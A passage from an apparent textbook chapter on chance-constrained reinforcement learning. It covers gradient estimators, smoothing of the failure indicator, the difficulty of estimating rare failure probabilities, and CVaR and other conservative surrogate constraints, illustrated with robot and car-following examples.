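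*Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan and colleagues, 2021) gives a longer account that includes the spread between runs. The average probability of safety hardly depends on the coefficients. With a 90% target, it stayed between 88.2% and 91.6% as $K_P$ varied from 3.75 to 60. At $K_P=60$, however, the spread was 6.6 percentage points, so a single run can still miss the target.

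They also trained a wheeled robot in simulation to follow a line past a moving obstacle and keep its distance for 25 steps with 99% probability. They then tested the real robot in five scenarios, in two of which they steered the obstacle aggressively to hit or block the robot. The robot got past the obstacle in all five and kept the required distance most of the time. Five trials show that the policy transfers to a real machine, but they are far too few to test a 1% limit on the failure probability.

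### Differentiating through the dynamics

The score-function method does not use a model of the dynamics. If the designer has a model $s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t,\xi_t)$, where $\xi_t$ is a random disturbance, an algorithm can get more information from each simulated trajectory. It draws the disturbances first and holds them fixed, then uses the chain rule to compute how a small change in $\theta$ alters the first action, the next state, the next action and so on. The policy can be deterministic. This calculation can show, for example, that braking slightly harder at step 12 would have widened the gap at step 20, whereas the score function shows only that the episode failed.

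Peng, Mu and colleagues, in *Model-Based Actor-Critic with Chance Constraint for Stochastic System*, applied this idea in an earlier method, the chance-constrained actor-critic. At each iteration it simulates 8,192 trajectories and counts the failures. If the policy fails more often than the limit allows, it moves the parameters along

$$\nabla J-b\,(\hat p-\delta)\,\nabla C,$$

where $C$ is the expected number of unsafe steps from the union bound and $b$ is a penalty weight that grows during training. If the policy meets the limit, it follows the reward gradient alone.

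The method uses the union bound only to choose a direction, and uses the true failure count to decide when to stop. The bound's overestimate therefore doesn't affect a policy that is already safe enough. But $\nabla C$ and $\nabla p$ can differ, because a policy can reduce $C$ by shortening a failure without preventing it.

Peng and colleagues compared the method with several others on a similar car-following task, in which the gap had to stay above 2 metres for 80 steps. The predictive controller and the safety shield solve an optimization problem before every action, and both use the union bound. The shield corrects the actions of a policy trained without constraints.

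| Method | Safety, 90% target | Reward | Safety, 99.9% target | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance-constrained actor-critic | 90.28% | 50.17 | 99.88% | 44.04 |
| Model-free learning with the union bound | 99.72% | 31.84 | 99.43% | 29.89 |
| Fixed penalty of 10 | 0.18% | 196.10 | 0.18% | 196.10 |
| Fixed penalty of 20 | 100.00% | 43.07 | 100.00% | 43.07 |
| Predictive controller | 99.41% | 43.50 | 99.95% | 42.15 |
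| Safety shield | 91.84% | 42.67 | 91.89% | 42.65 |

At the 90% target, the actor-critic used nearly all of its allowed failure probability and received about 15% more reward than the predictive controller, which used less than half of its own. Raising the fixed penalty from 10 to 20 increased safety from almost 0% to 100%, a jump like the one-move robot's at $\lambda=300$. The union bound explains only part of the model-free method's low reward. At the 99.9% target, that method was less safe and received less reward than the predictive controller with the same bound, so it had not learned the task well.

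The actor-critic's 99.88% means a failure probability of 0.12%, a fifth above the 0.1% limit. Peng and colleagues argue that a slight shortfall matters little because the threshold only measures a level of safety. They report fluctuations of up to 0.5 percentage points, which is negligible for a 10% limit but five times a 0.1% limit.

With the model, the actor-critic converged within 1,000 iterations, at least five times faster than the model-free method, which took about 5,000. Once trained, the network chose an action in 0.05 milliseconds, while the predictive controller needed 8.2. These results all depend on the model, so if the real front car brakes harder than any simulated disturbance, the measured failure probability does not apply on the road.

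### Smoothing the indicator

Differentiating through the dynamics, unlike using the score function, requires the algorithm to replace the failure indicator's jump with a gradual transition. With the disturbances fixed, a small change in $\theta$ almost never turns a safe trajectory into a failed one. The indicator's derivative is therefore zero on nearly every trajectory, and averaging these derivatives gives no information about the gradient of the failure probability.

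The chance-constrained actor-critic smooths the cost of each step with a sigmoid, which gives 0.27 when the gap is 2.1 metres and 0.73 when it is 1.9. At 2.5 metres the cost is only 0.0067, but over 80 steps it adds up to 0.54, even though a car that holds that gap never fails. The smoothed total therefore does not measure failures, and the method counts real failures separately.

The proportional-integral method instead multiplies smoothed safety indicators across steps, so that the product approximates the probability of staying safe throughout. For a margin $z$, which is negative inside the unsafe set, each factor is

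$$\phi_w(z)=\frac{1+b_1w}{1+b_2w\,e^{-z/w}},$$

where $w$ sets the width of the slope and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are constants. Peng and colleagues cite a theorem from stochastic optimization: under mild assumptions, the gradient of the average product converges to the true gradient as $w$ approaches 0. This holds even if the safe set and the dynamics are nonlinear.

Some bias remains at any fixed width. Suppose the smallest margin in an episode is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the algorithm smooths the jump with a Gaussian curve of width $\sigma/2$. The smoothing has the same effect as adding independent noise to the margin.

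| True failure probability | Smoothed failure probability | Smoothed gradient relative to true gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.6% | 1.05 |
| 0.1% | 0.29% | 2.3 |

The same width that is harmless at a failure probability of 10% more than doubles the gradient at 0.1%, because the tail of the distribution changes quickly over a distance of $\sigma/2$. A narrower slope reduces the bias but makes the estimate noisier, because fewer trajectories fall on the slope.

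Peng and colleagues found widths from 0.001 to 0.1 acceptable in the driving task and used 0.07 for the wheeled robot. With distances in metres, $\phi_w$ at this width falls to half its maximum only when the robot is 0.24 metres closer to the obstacle than the constraint permits. The constraint required the centres to be at least 0.9 metres apart, and the bodies would touch at 0.8, so the gradient was steepest for trajectories that had already ended in a collision. Because the method sets $\lambda$ from the real failure count, this bias changes the direction of each step but not the limit the method aims for.

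### What convergence theory covers

Gradient methods generally find only a stationary point, a policy that no small change improves, such as a route on the worse side of the stairwell. Chen and colleagues therefore describe gradient ascent with a fixed multiplier as a local method. Their result on average reward compares the algorithm with the best possible policy only because they assume that the ideal version finds a near-global maximum at every step.

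Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a stronger result for expected-cost constraints. The expected performance of their algorithm's final policy, not just the average over training, approaches that of the best feasible policy. They add a term to the Lagrangian that penalizes large multipliers, which stops the multiplier from cycling. For a constraint on failure probability, the regularized Lagrangian is $J-\lambda(p-\delta)+\tfrac{\omega}{2}\lambda^2$, which the algorithm maximizes over the policy and minimizes over $\lambda$.

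This term can leave the failure probability above the limit, because the best multiplier for a given policy is now $\max(p-\delta,0)/\omega$, the same as in a penalty method with weight $1/\omega$. With $\omega=1/100{,}000$, the one-move robot would again settle at a failure probability of 0.8% instead of 0.5%. Montenegro and colleagues bound this excess and point out that the designer can tighten the limit in advance to compensate.

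Their theorem needs four conditions:

- An optimal pair of policy and multiplier exists, with no duality gap.
- The Lagrangian satisfies gradient domination, which means that a small gradient implies a nearly optimal value, up to a fixed error.
- The objective and the constraints change smoothly with the parameters.
- The gradient estimates are unbiased and have bounded variance.

Gradient domination is the most demanding condition. It rules out cases like the robot stuck on the wrong side of the stairwell. Researchers have proved it for some policies that store separate parameters for every state, and for more general policies under further assumptions that leave a residual error. A smoothed indicator violates the fourth condition because its gradient is biased.

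The theorem's upper bound on the number of samples grows roughly as $\epsilon^{-4}$ in the best case and $\epsilon^{-6}$ in the worst, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. Halving the error therefore multiplies the bound by 16 to 64. Lowering the failure limit from 10% to 0.1% with the same relative accuracy requires an error 100 times smaller, which multiplies the bound by at least $10^8$. Training may need far fewer samples in practice.

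Montenegro and colleagues include chance constraints in their software framework but warn that the guarantees do not extend to risk measures in general, because the Lagrangian may lose its smoothness or gradient domination. Including the failure flag in the state partly removes this obstacle, because the failure probability becomes an expected cost and the theorem applies if its conditions hold for the enlarged problem. The known results for policies with separate parameters in every state then also require separate parameters for each value of the flag, so they do not cover a policy that ignores the flag.

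No convergence theorem certifies the particular network that a training run produces. Lu and Yi, who use the score-function gradient for failures defined by total cost, therefore accept a trained policy only if it passes a separate statistical test.

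## Why small failure probabilities are hard to optimize from samples

The score-function gradient is correct on average at any failure probability, but only failed episodes contribute to it. At a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, a learner needs about a million episodes to estimate the gradient to within 10%, even in the simplest case. Training batches are usually far smaller, and most of them contain no failures.

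### How many failures an estimate needs

Let $N$ now stand for the number of simulated episodes and $\hat p$ for the fraction that fail. Each episode adds an independent 0 or 1, so the variance of $\hat p$ is $p(1-p)/N$. Dividing the standard deviation by $p$ gives the relative error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}} .$$

Since $Np$ is the expected number of failures, the accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of failures sampled. A hundred failures give a relative error of about 10%, whether they come from 10,000 episodes or a million.

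The gradient estimate is the average of $F(h)S(h)$ over the episodes. A failed episode contributes its score and a safe one contributes nothing, so the average contribution is $p\,\mathbb{E}[S\mid F=1]$ and the average squared contribution is $p\,\mathbb{E}[\|S\|^2\mid F=1]$. The expected squared error, relative to the squared length of the true gradient, is therefore

$$\frac1N\Big(\frac{\kappa}{p}-1\Big),\qquad \kappa=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|^2\mid F=1\big]}{\big\|\mathbb{E}[S\mid F=1]\big\|^2}.$$

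The number $\kappa$ is at least 1, and it equals 1 when all failed episodes have the same score. This holds for the one-move robot, which can fail only after a short move. With $p=0.01$ and a single episode, the formula gives a relative error of $\sqrt{99}\approx9.95$. Multiplying this by the true gradient of 0.005 gives the standard deviation of 0.050 found earlier. With $p=0.0001$, a relative error of 10% requires $N\approx1{,}000{,}000$ episodes.

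Longer episodes raise $\kappa$. Suppose the robot makes 100 moves and can fall only at move 50. The same parameter controls every move, and its current value makes each choice a fair coin flip. In a failed episode, move 50 contributes 0.5 to the score, while each of the other 99 contributes 0.5 or −0.5 at random. The mean score is 0.5 and the mean squared score is 25, so $\kappa=100$ and the number of episodes needed rises from one million to 100 million. The learner can drop the scores of moves made after the failure, because they average to zero. This halves $\kappa$ to 50, but the noise from the 49 earlier moves remains.

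A learner doesn't need 10% accuracy at every update if its steps are small, because errors partly cancel over many updates. Chen and colleagues update the policy after every episode. But this averaging requires the policy to stay nearly the same while enough failures accumulate. Over the 250,000 episodes of their navigation task, a policy that fails 5% of the time produces about 12,500 failures, and one that fails 0.01% of the time produces about 25.

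### Training on empty batches

Suppose the one-move robot, which slips on 2% of short moves, now chooses the short move in only 0.5% of episodes. Its failure probability is $0.005\times0.02=0.0001$. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, the number of failures has this distribution:

| Failures in the batch | Probability | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0 |
| 1 | 9.0% | 0.1%, ten times the true value |
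| 2 or more | 0.5% | at least 0.2% |

With $\lambda=300$, the reward and the penalty balance, so the average gradient of $J-\lambda p$ is zero. In a batch with no failures, the penalty contributes nothing, and the reward pushes the parameter towards the short move with an average gradient of 0.03. In a batch with one failure, the penalty pushes the other way with a gradient of 0.30. These gradients cancel over ten batches with one failure in total, but no single batch gives a gradient close to the correct value of zero.

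Capping the size of each gradient, which many implementations do to keep training stable, is therefore harmful here. With a cap of 0.1, nine batches without a failure would still push the robot towards the short move by a total of 0.27, while the batch with the failure would push back by only 0.1. The robot would become less safe even though $\lambda$ is correct.

The multiplier receives the same poor information. Set the failure limit to $\delta=0.0001$, so that the robot is exactly at the limit, and update $\lambda$ by $100{,}000\,(\hat p-\delta)$ after each batch. An empty batch lowers $\lambda$ by 10 and a batch with one failure raises it by 90. If the policy stays fixed, 30 batches might go like this:

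| Batches | Failures | $\lambda$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 300 |
| 1–14 | 0 | 160 |
| 15 | 1 | 250 |
| 16–17 | 0 | 230 |
| 18 | 1 | 320 |
| 19–30 | 0 | 200 |

Two failures in 30,000 episodes is an ordinary result when the expected number is three. Yet $\lambda$ is below 300 after almost every batch, so a policy free to change would have shifted towards the short move for most of this time. There is also a 5% chance that all 30 batches contain no failures, which would bring $\lambda$ down to zero.

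A smaller step size reduces these swings but slows the response to a real increase in failure probability. With a step size of 1,000 instead of 100,000, an empty batch lowers $\lambda$ by only 0.1. If the robot's failure probability then rose to 0.1%, ten times the limit, $\lambda$ would take about 100 batches to rise by 90, and the robot would fail about 100 times in the meantime. The proportional-integral update from the previous chapter also depends on $\hat p$, so it has the same trade-off between noise and delay.

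### Weighting by safety or by failure

The gradient of $p$ is also minus the gradient of the probability of staying safe, so a learner can add up the scores of safe episodes and reverse the sign. The average is the same, but the relative squared error becomes

$$\frac1N\Big(\frac{(1-p)\,\kappa'}{p^2}-1\Big),\qquad \kappa'=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|S\|^2\mid F=0\big]}{\big\|\mathbb{E}[S\mid F=1]\big\|^2}.$$

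The number of episodes needed now grows as $1/p^2$ instead of $1/p$. For a one-move robot that chooses each move half the time and slips on 0.02% of short moves, $p=0.0001$ and $\kappa=\kappa'=1$. Estimating the gradient to within 10% then takes about a million episodes with the failure indicator and about 10 billion with the safety indicator. In a typical 10,000 episodes, the safety version adds up 9,999 scores that almost cancel, and the noise is much larger than the small remainder that carries the signal.

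Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from every weight removes the difference. A baseline of 1 turns the safety version into the failure version with the sign reversed. The baseline has to be within roughly $\sqrt p$ of 1. For this robot, a baseline of 0.99 doubles the squared error, and a baseline of 0.95 makes it 26 times as large.

Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, prove a related result for training on rare events. When ordinary data contribute nothing to the gradient on average, discarding them leaves the expected gradient unchanged. If the squared size of a contribution is also independent of whether the event is rare, the variance is multiplied by at most the event's frequency, so for a one-in-a-million event it becomes at least a million times smaller. Liu and Feng warn that training on crashes alone may not be enough for a self-driving car,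 because near misses show how the car avoided a crash. The average gradient of the failure probability requires only the failed episodes, but near misses can still reduce the noise in its estimate if the learner can judge how dangerous they were.

Published methods differ in which version they use:

- Chen and colleagues' SPG-REINFORCE uses the safety indicator with no baseline. At a failure probability of 5%, with $\kappa=\kappa'=1$, this makes the squared error about 20 times as large as with the failure indicator. At 0.01% the factor would be about 10,000.
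- Their SPG-Actor-Critic uses the estimated probability of staying safe, also with no baseline.
- Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a bonus for safety to the reward. They mostly train with PPO, a common learning algorithm that normally subtracts a learned estimate of future reward. That estimate acts as a baseline, though not a perfect one.
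- Lu and Yi multiply the scores by the indicator of a violation, which is the failure version.

### What a learned critic can and cannot do

A learned critic reduces the noise of single-episode outcomes but adds its own errors. For the robot that slips on 0.02% of short moves, the true probabilities of staying safe are 0.9998 for the short move and 1 for the long one. If a critic estimates them as 0.9999 and 0.9995, both estimates are within 0.001 of the truth. But the critic rates the short move as safer, so the gradient points the wrong way and is twice as large as the true one. Simulating more episodes with the same critic doesn't help, because its bias does not average out.

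A critic error that is the same for every action is harmless because it acts as a baseline. The critic therefore has to estimate the differences between actions accurately, and these are as small as the failure probabilities. Liu and Feng similarly argue that when predicting how other drivers behave, a small absolute error could be fatal if a dangerous manoeuvre has a probability of one in a million.

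The usual training objective barely penalizes a critic for missing such differences. Chen and colleagues train their critic to minimize the squared difference between its predictions and the actual outcomes. For the same robot, a critic that always predicts certain safety has a mean squared error of 0.0001, while the exact critic's error is 0.00009998, only 0.02% lower.

The critic can still learn from near misses. If the robot reaches a tile beside the edge row in one episode out of 100, and falls from there one time in 100, its failure probability is again 0.0001. In 10,000 episodes it reaches the tile about 100 times and falls about once. Those 100 visits are enough to learn which earlier moves lead to the tile, and so to find roughly the right direction for those moves. But one fall is too little data to estimate the risk at the tile accurately. The estimate could easily be zero or 3%,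 and how much reward to give up depends on it.

Prior knowledge can partly make up for the shortage of sampled failures. For the navigation task, Chen and colleagues used a two-parameter critic whose only input was the distance to the nearest obstacle, which made it easy to learn that obstacles are dangerous. A general neural network has to learn which states are dangerous from the failures in its training data.

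### Safer policies produce less data

As training makes failures rarer, the gradient that keeps the policy safe becomes noisier. The table assumes $\kappa=1$ and a fixed batch of 1,000 episodes.

| Failure probability | Expected failures per batch | Relative error of the gradient | Episodes for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9% | 900 |
| 1% | 10 | 31% | 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 100% | 99,900 |
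| 0.01% | 0.1 | 316% | 999,900 |

The reward gradient does not generally get noisier in this way, because every episode earns some reward. A policy that has stopped failing therefore still gets clear information about how to earn more, but almost none about how close it is to failing. Meanwhile, $\lambda$ falls after every safe episode and the critic trains almost entirely on safe outcomes. Eventually the policy takes more risk and failures return. The ordinary multiplier update can hold $\lambda$ steady above zero only if episodes keep failing at the rate $\delta$.

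Storing old failures is of limited help because earlier policies produced them and the current policy may fail in other ways. The learner can correct for the change in policy by reweighting the old episodes, but the weights become very uneven once the policies differ substantially. Failures are also scarce in simulated safety testing. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) notes that well-designed systems fail so rarely that plain random simulation is typically inefficient. Liu and Feng cite an average of about 100 million miles per fatality for human-level driving.

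*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2016) gave an early account of the effect on policy gradients. It considers a penalty $r$ for an accident that happens with probability $p$. The average penalty is $pr$, so $r$ must be much larger than $1/p$ to outweigh ordinary rewards of around 1. The variance of the total reward grows with $pr^2$, which is then also much larger than $1/p$. With $p=0.0001$ and $r=100{,}000$, the penalty averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1,000.

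### A sliding window

Chen and Paternain tried to reduce the variance of the gradient in long episodes. They point out that the direct gradient of the joint constraint is unbiased but depends on the outcome of the whole episode, so its estimates vary widely. A budget on unsafe steps allows standard algorithms with less variance, but it solves a stricter problem. They propose a constraint between the two, based on windows of $k+1$ consecutive steps:

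$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=k}^{T}\ \prod_{u=t-k}^{t}\mathbf{1}\{s_u\notin U\}\Big]\ \ge\ T+1-k-\delta .$$

The left-hand side is the expected number of completely safe windows. An episode has $T+1-k$ windows, so the constraint allows at most $\delta$ of them, on average, to contain an unsafe step. By the union bound, this guarantees $p\le\delta$. With $k=0$ the constraint is the budget on unsafe steps, and with $k=T$ it is the joint constraint.

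The constraint as written at first gets stricter as the window grows, because one unsafe step in the middle of an episode makes one window unsafe when $k=0$ but six when $k=5$. This contradicts Chen and Paternain's argument that a longer window reduces the bias by bringing the problem closer to the joint constraint.

Their algorithm, however, adjusts $\lambda$ according to whether whole episodes were safe, and uses the window only to shape the reward: at each step, the policy earns a bonus of $\lambda$ if the last $k+1$ steps were all safe. With $k=0$, the policy loses 20 times as much bonus for a 20-step failure as for a one-step failure. With $k=5$, it loses 25 bonuses for the 20-step failure and 6 for the one-step failure, a ratio of about 4. A longer window therefore makes the penalty depend less on how long a failure lasts, which brings it closer to a fixed penalty per failed episode.

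The experiments used a simulated ball and a simulated car, each with three tasks: running along a corridor within a speed limit, circling inside a boundary, and reaching goals among obstacles. Each task lasted 200 steps, the failure limit was 5%, and the window had $k=5$. Each cell gives the return and the percentage of safe episodes at the end of training.

| Task | Budget on unsafe steps ($k=0$) | Joint constraint ($k=T$) | Window ($k=5$) |
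|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, run | 373.8, 60% | 3.1, 61% | 379.9, 87% |
| Ball, circle | 103.3, 63% | 18.1, 81% | 142.9, 84% |
| Ball, reach | 0.93, 66% | −0.66, 76% | 1.48, 80% |
| Car, run | 240.7, 56% | 71.2, 87% | 230.3, 88% |
| Car, circle | 54.9, 75% | 26.9, 96% | 63.7, 82% |
| Car, reach | 1.18, 89% | 0.01, 97% | 1.69, 88% |

The table shows that the window gave a better compromise between return and safety in several tasks, with both the highest return and the highest safety in all three ball tasks. But it missed the 95% safety target in every task, failing in 12% to 20% of episodes, about two and a half to four times the 5% limit. Only the joint constraint reached 95%, in two car tasks, where it had the lowest return of the three methods. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ on average for as long as the policy fails in more than 5% of episodes, so the window runs had probably not settled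 when training ended after 3,000 iterations.

The window also addresses a shortage of safe episodes, whereas the rest of this chapter concerns a shortage of failures. With $k=T$, the policy can earn the bonus only once, at the end of an episode that was safe for all 200 steps. Such episodes can be extremely rare early in training. In the two running tasks, the policy trained without a constraint was never safe. A short window rewards six safe steps in a row, which even a poor policy can manage. But if the policy fails once in 10,000 episodes, the other 9,999 earn every bonus whatever the value of $k$, so the window gives no more information about failures.

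Assigning a single cost when the failure flag changes would remove the dependence on the failure's length, but Chen and Paternain did not include this option in their comparison.

### How small a limit researchers have tested

Most of these experiments use failure limits of 5% or more, at which a batch of 1,000 episodes contains dozens of failures.

| Work | Year | Task | Smallest stated limit | Failures per 1,000 episodes at the limit |
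|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 2021 | Car following | 0.1% | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2023 | Navigation, moon landing | 5% | 50 |
| Chen and Paternain | 2024 | Ball and car tasks | 5% | 50 |
| Lu and Yi | 2026 | Synthetic problem | 13% | 130 |

This list is not exhaustive, and other researchers may have tested smaller limits. The 0.1% result relied on differentiating through a model of the dynamics, not on the scores of failed episodes. The failure count still came from simulation. At a failure probability of 0.1%, the chance-constrained actor-critic's 8,192 trajectories per iteration contain about eight failures, so the estimated probability has a relative error of 35%. The three later works all learn without a model of the dynamics, and none has a stated limit below 5%.

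Lu and Yi's experiment shows how much simulation the score function can require even when failures are common. Their problem has eight decision states, each with a safe and a risky action, and the policy has one parameter per state. They trained it on 168 million trajectories, aiming for a failure probability of 12.3% to leave a margin below the 13% limit. The selected policy failed 12.6% of the time and earned 4.30, compared with 4.40 for the best deterministic policy within the limit. If the number of trajectories grew as $1/p$, the same relative accuracy at a limit of 0.01% would take more than 200 billion. This estimate is rough, because 168 million may be far more than this small problem needs.

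Other recent work avoids the failure indicator but also uses limits of a few percent. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller for a 349-day flight from Earth to Mars. The spacecraft must arrive within Mars's sphere of influence with 95% probability, and each engine impulse must stay within its maximum with the same probability. These 5% limits apply separately rather than jointly. To check each limit, the algorithm simulates many flights, sorts them by how far they exceed the requirement, and penalizes the policy if the value at the 95th percentile is too high.

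The size of this penalty indicates how far the policy is from meeting the limit, but it becomes unreliable when the limit is much smaller than one divided by the number of flights. With 1,000 flights and a limit of 0.01%, the required percentile is the worst flight. The penalty is then zero whenever no flight fails, so a policy whose failure rate is ten times the limit has a 37% chance of receiving no penalty.

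## Replacing the failure probability with CVaR and other upper bounds

The failure probability counts an episode that barely avoids failure the same as one that was never in danger, so a batch without failures doesn't show how close the policy came to failing. A common remedy is to use a function that rises gradually with cost and never falls below the failure indicator. Keeping its average at or below $\delta$ guarantees $p\le\delta$, and near misses contribute to the gradient. However, the policy becomes more cautious than $p\le\delta$ requires. Even with the least cautious of these functions, the gradient still comes from very few episodes when $\delta$ is small.

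### A function above the indicator

Suppose the robot carries a fragile load across the room. Each bump adds to a total cost $C$, and the load breaks if the total exceeds a threshold $d=10$. Let $\varphi$ be any function that is at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 whenever $C>d$. The failure indicator then never exceeds $\varphi(C)$, and taking averages gives

$$p(\pi)=\mathbb{P}_\pi(C>d)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\varphi(C)].$$

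Requiring $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\varphi(C)]\le\delta$ is therefore a conservative surrogate constraint. The union bound is an example, where $C$ is the number of unsafe steps and $\varphi(C)=C$.

Nemirovski and Shapiro built a general class of such approximations from convex functions. They wanted a problem that a computer can solve efficiently, because chance constraints in their original form are in general computationally intractable (Nemirovski, 2012, *On safe tractable approximations of chance constraints*). If the cost is a convex function of the decision variables and $\varphi$ is convex and increasing, the surrogate constraint is convex too. A neural-network policy doesn't get this benefit, because its cost is not convex in the network's parameters, but the surrogate still provides the guarantee on $p$ and a gradient that responds to costs below the threshold.

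### Markov, Cantelli and exponential conditions

If the cost is never negative, the simplest choice is the straight line $\varphi(c)=c/d$. This gives Markov's inequality, and the surrogate constraint is an ordinary expected-cost budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C]\le\delta d .$$

For the fragile load and a failure limit of 1%, the average cost must stay below 0.1. A robot whose crossings all cost between 1 and 3 never breaks the load, but its average cost is at least ten times the allowed value.

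Cantelli's inequality also uses the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the cost, along with its mean $\mu$, which must be below $d$. It comes from a parabola that equals 1 at the threshold:

$$\varphi(c)=\Big(\frac{c-\mu+u}{d-\mu+u}\Big)^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\varphi(C)]=\frac{\sigma^2+u^2}{(d-\mu+u)^2}.$$

Any $u\ge0$ gives a valid bound, and $u=\sigma^2/(d-\mu)$ gives the smallest one:

$$\mathbb{P}(C>d)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(d-\mu)^2}.$$

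The right-hand side is at most $\delta$ when the mean lies at least $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$ below the threshold.

A parabola rises on both sides, so episodes with unusually low cost also count against the policy. Suppose every crossing has a cost of 9. The standard deviation is zero and the policy passes. If the robot then learns to make half its crossings at zero cost, the mean and the standard deviation both become 4.5, and the bound on the failure probability rises from 0 to 40%, even though the load never breaks under either policy.

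The exponential function $\varphi(c)=e^{s(c-d)}$, with $s>0$, rises slowly below the threshold and steeply above it. Taking logarithms and choosing the best $s$ turns the condition into

$$\inf_{s>0}\ \frac1s\ln\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{sC}]}{\delta}\ \le\ d .$$

The left-hand side is the entropic value-at-risk, which is finite only if $e^{sC}$ has a finite average for some $s > 0$. For some heavy-tailed costs, such as a log-normal one, this average is infinite for every $s > 0$, so no policy can satisfy the constraint.

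### CVaR

Conditional value-at-risk comes from a hinge, a function that is zero up to a point $\nu<d$ and then rises in a straight line to reach 1 at $d$:

$$\varphi_\nu(c)=\frac{(c-\nu)^+}{d-\nu},\qquad (x)^+=\max(x,0).$$

Multiplying out the condition $\mathbb{E}[\varphi_\nu(C)]\le\delta$ gives $\nu+\mathbb{E}[(C-\nu)^+]/\delta\le d$. A policy needs to satisfy this for only one $\nu$, so the designer can use the one with the smallest left-hand side. That minimum is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for CVaR:

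$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(C)=\min_\nu\Big\{\nu+\frac1\delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)^+\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $\nu$ is the value-at-risk, the level that the cost exceeds with probability $\delta$ (for a continuous cost). At this $\nu$, the formula gives the average cost over the worst $\delta$ fraction of episodes.

Limiting CVaR, here the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes, guarantees that at most 1% of episodes exceed the limit. If that average is 10 or less, the lowest cost among those episodes is at most 10. The other 99% have costs no higher than that, so none of them exceeds 10.

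Suppose the robot makes 1,000 crossings, and the ten highest costs are 14, 11, 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7 and 7. Their average, 8.8, is the CVaR at a tail fraction of 1%, so the policy passes. The load broke in two crossings, or 0.2%. If the highest cost had been 40 instead of 14, CVaR would be 11.4 and the policy would fail, although the load would still have broken only twice.

CVaR is the least cautious condition that any convex $\varphi$ can provide. A convex $\varphi$ that is at least 1 just above the threshold $d$ is never below some line that equals 1 at $d$. Call the line's slope $a$. If $a$ is positive, $\varphi$ is also never below the hinge with $\nu=d-1/a$, because $\varphi$ is never negative, so the hinge's average is no higher. If $a$ is zero or negative, $\varphi$ is also at least 1 for every cost up to $d$, so its average cannot meet a limit below 100%. Every policy that passes the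 Markov, Cantelli or exponential condition therefore passes the CVaR condition too. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) states this ordering for Cantelli, CVaR and the exact constraint.

Nonconvex functions can get closer to the indicator. For example, a ramp that stops rising at 1 has the same value however far a cost exceeds the threshold. *Sequential Convex Approximations to Joint Chance Constrained Programs* (Hong, Yang and Zhang, 2011) proposes solving a sequence of convex problems instead of using a single convex approximation.

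The score-function gradient does not need convexity, so a designer who only cares about the probability of failure can cap the cost at a value somewhat above $d$ before computing CVaR. The cap does not change which episodes fail, so the guarantee still holds. With a cap of 12, the ten high-cost crossings above have a CVaR of 8.6, whether the worst one has a cost of 14 or 40.

### How much caution each condition adds

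For a normally distributed cost, each condition requires the mean to be at least a certain number of standard deviations below the threshold. That number is $z=\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$ for the exact constraint, $\phi(z)/\delta$ for CVaR, where $\phi$ is the standard normal density, and $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$ for the exponential bound.

| Condition | Required gap at δ = 1% | Actual failure probability at that gap | Required gap at δ = 0.01% |
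|---|---|---|---|
| Exact constraint | 2.33 | 1% | 3.72 |
| CVaR | 2.67 | 0.38% | 3.96 |
| Exponential | 3.03 | 0.12% | 4.29 |
| Cantelli | 9.95 | about 1 in 10²³ | 100 |

CVaR adds about a third of a standard deviation at 1% and a quarter at 0.01%. In both cases the policy's failure probability is about 38% of the allowed value. Cantelli's condition is far stricter because it has to hold for every distribution with the same mean and variance, including one that puts a probability of exactly $\delta$ on the threshold.

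The table omits Markov's inequality because it requires a non-negative cost, and a normal cost can be negative. To include it in a comparison, take a non-negative cost with mean 1 that exceeds any level $c \ge 0$ with probability $e^{-c}$. At a failure limit of 1%, the smallest threshold that satisfies the constraint is 4.61 for the exact probability, 5.61 for CVaR, 7.64 for the exponential bound, 10.95 for Cantelli's inequality and 100 for Markov's.

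A designer can recover some of the lost reward by choosing a larger tail fraction, which also lets more episodes contribute to the estimate. For a normal cost, limiting CVaR at a tail fraction of 2.6% gives a failure probability of about 1%. But the right fraction depends on the cost distribution, so the designer gives up the automatic guarantee and has to measure the failure probability separately.

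### When failure is all or nothing

Now suppose the only cost is falling down the stairwell, so $C$ is 1 if the robot falls and 0 otherwise. For $\nu$ between 0 and 1, the expression in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula is

$$\nu+\frac{p\,(1-\nu)}{\delta}=\frac p\delta+\nu\Big(1-\frac p\delta\Big).$$

If $p\le\delta$, the minimum is at $\nu=0$ and CVaR equals $p/\delta$, so keeping CVaR below 1 is equivalent to keeping $p<\delta$. Its gradient is $\nabla p/\delta$, which a learner has to estimate from the same few falls as $\nabla p$, with the same relative error.

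If a policy breaks the limit, so that $p>\delta$, the minimum is at $\nu=1$ and the CVaR of the failure indicator equals 1 whatever the value of $p$. At a failure limit of 1%, CVaR does not change when a policy improves from falling in half its crossings to falling in 5%, so the gradient is zero when the policy most needs to improve. The same happens with a capped cost once more than a fraction $\delta$ of episodes reach the cap, so the cap should not be too close to the threshold.

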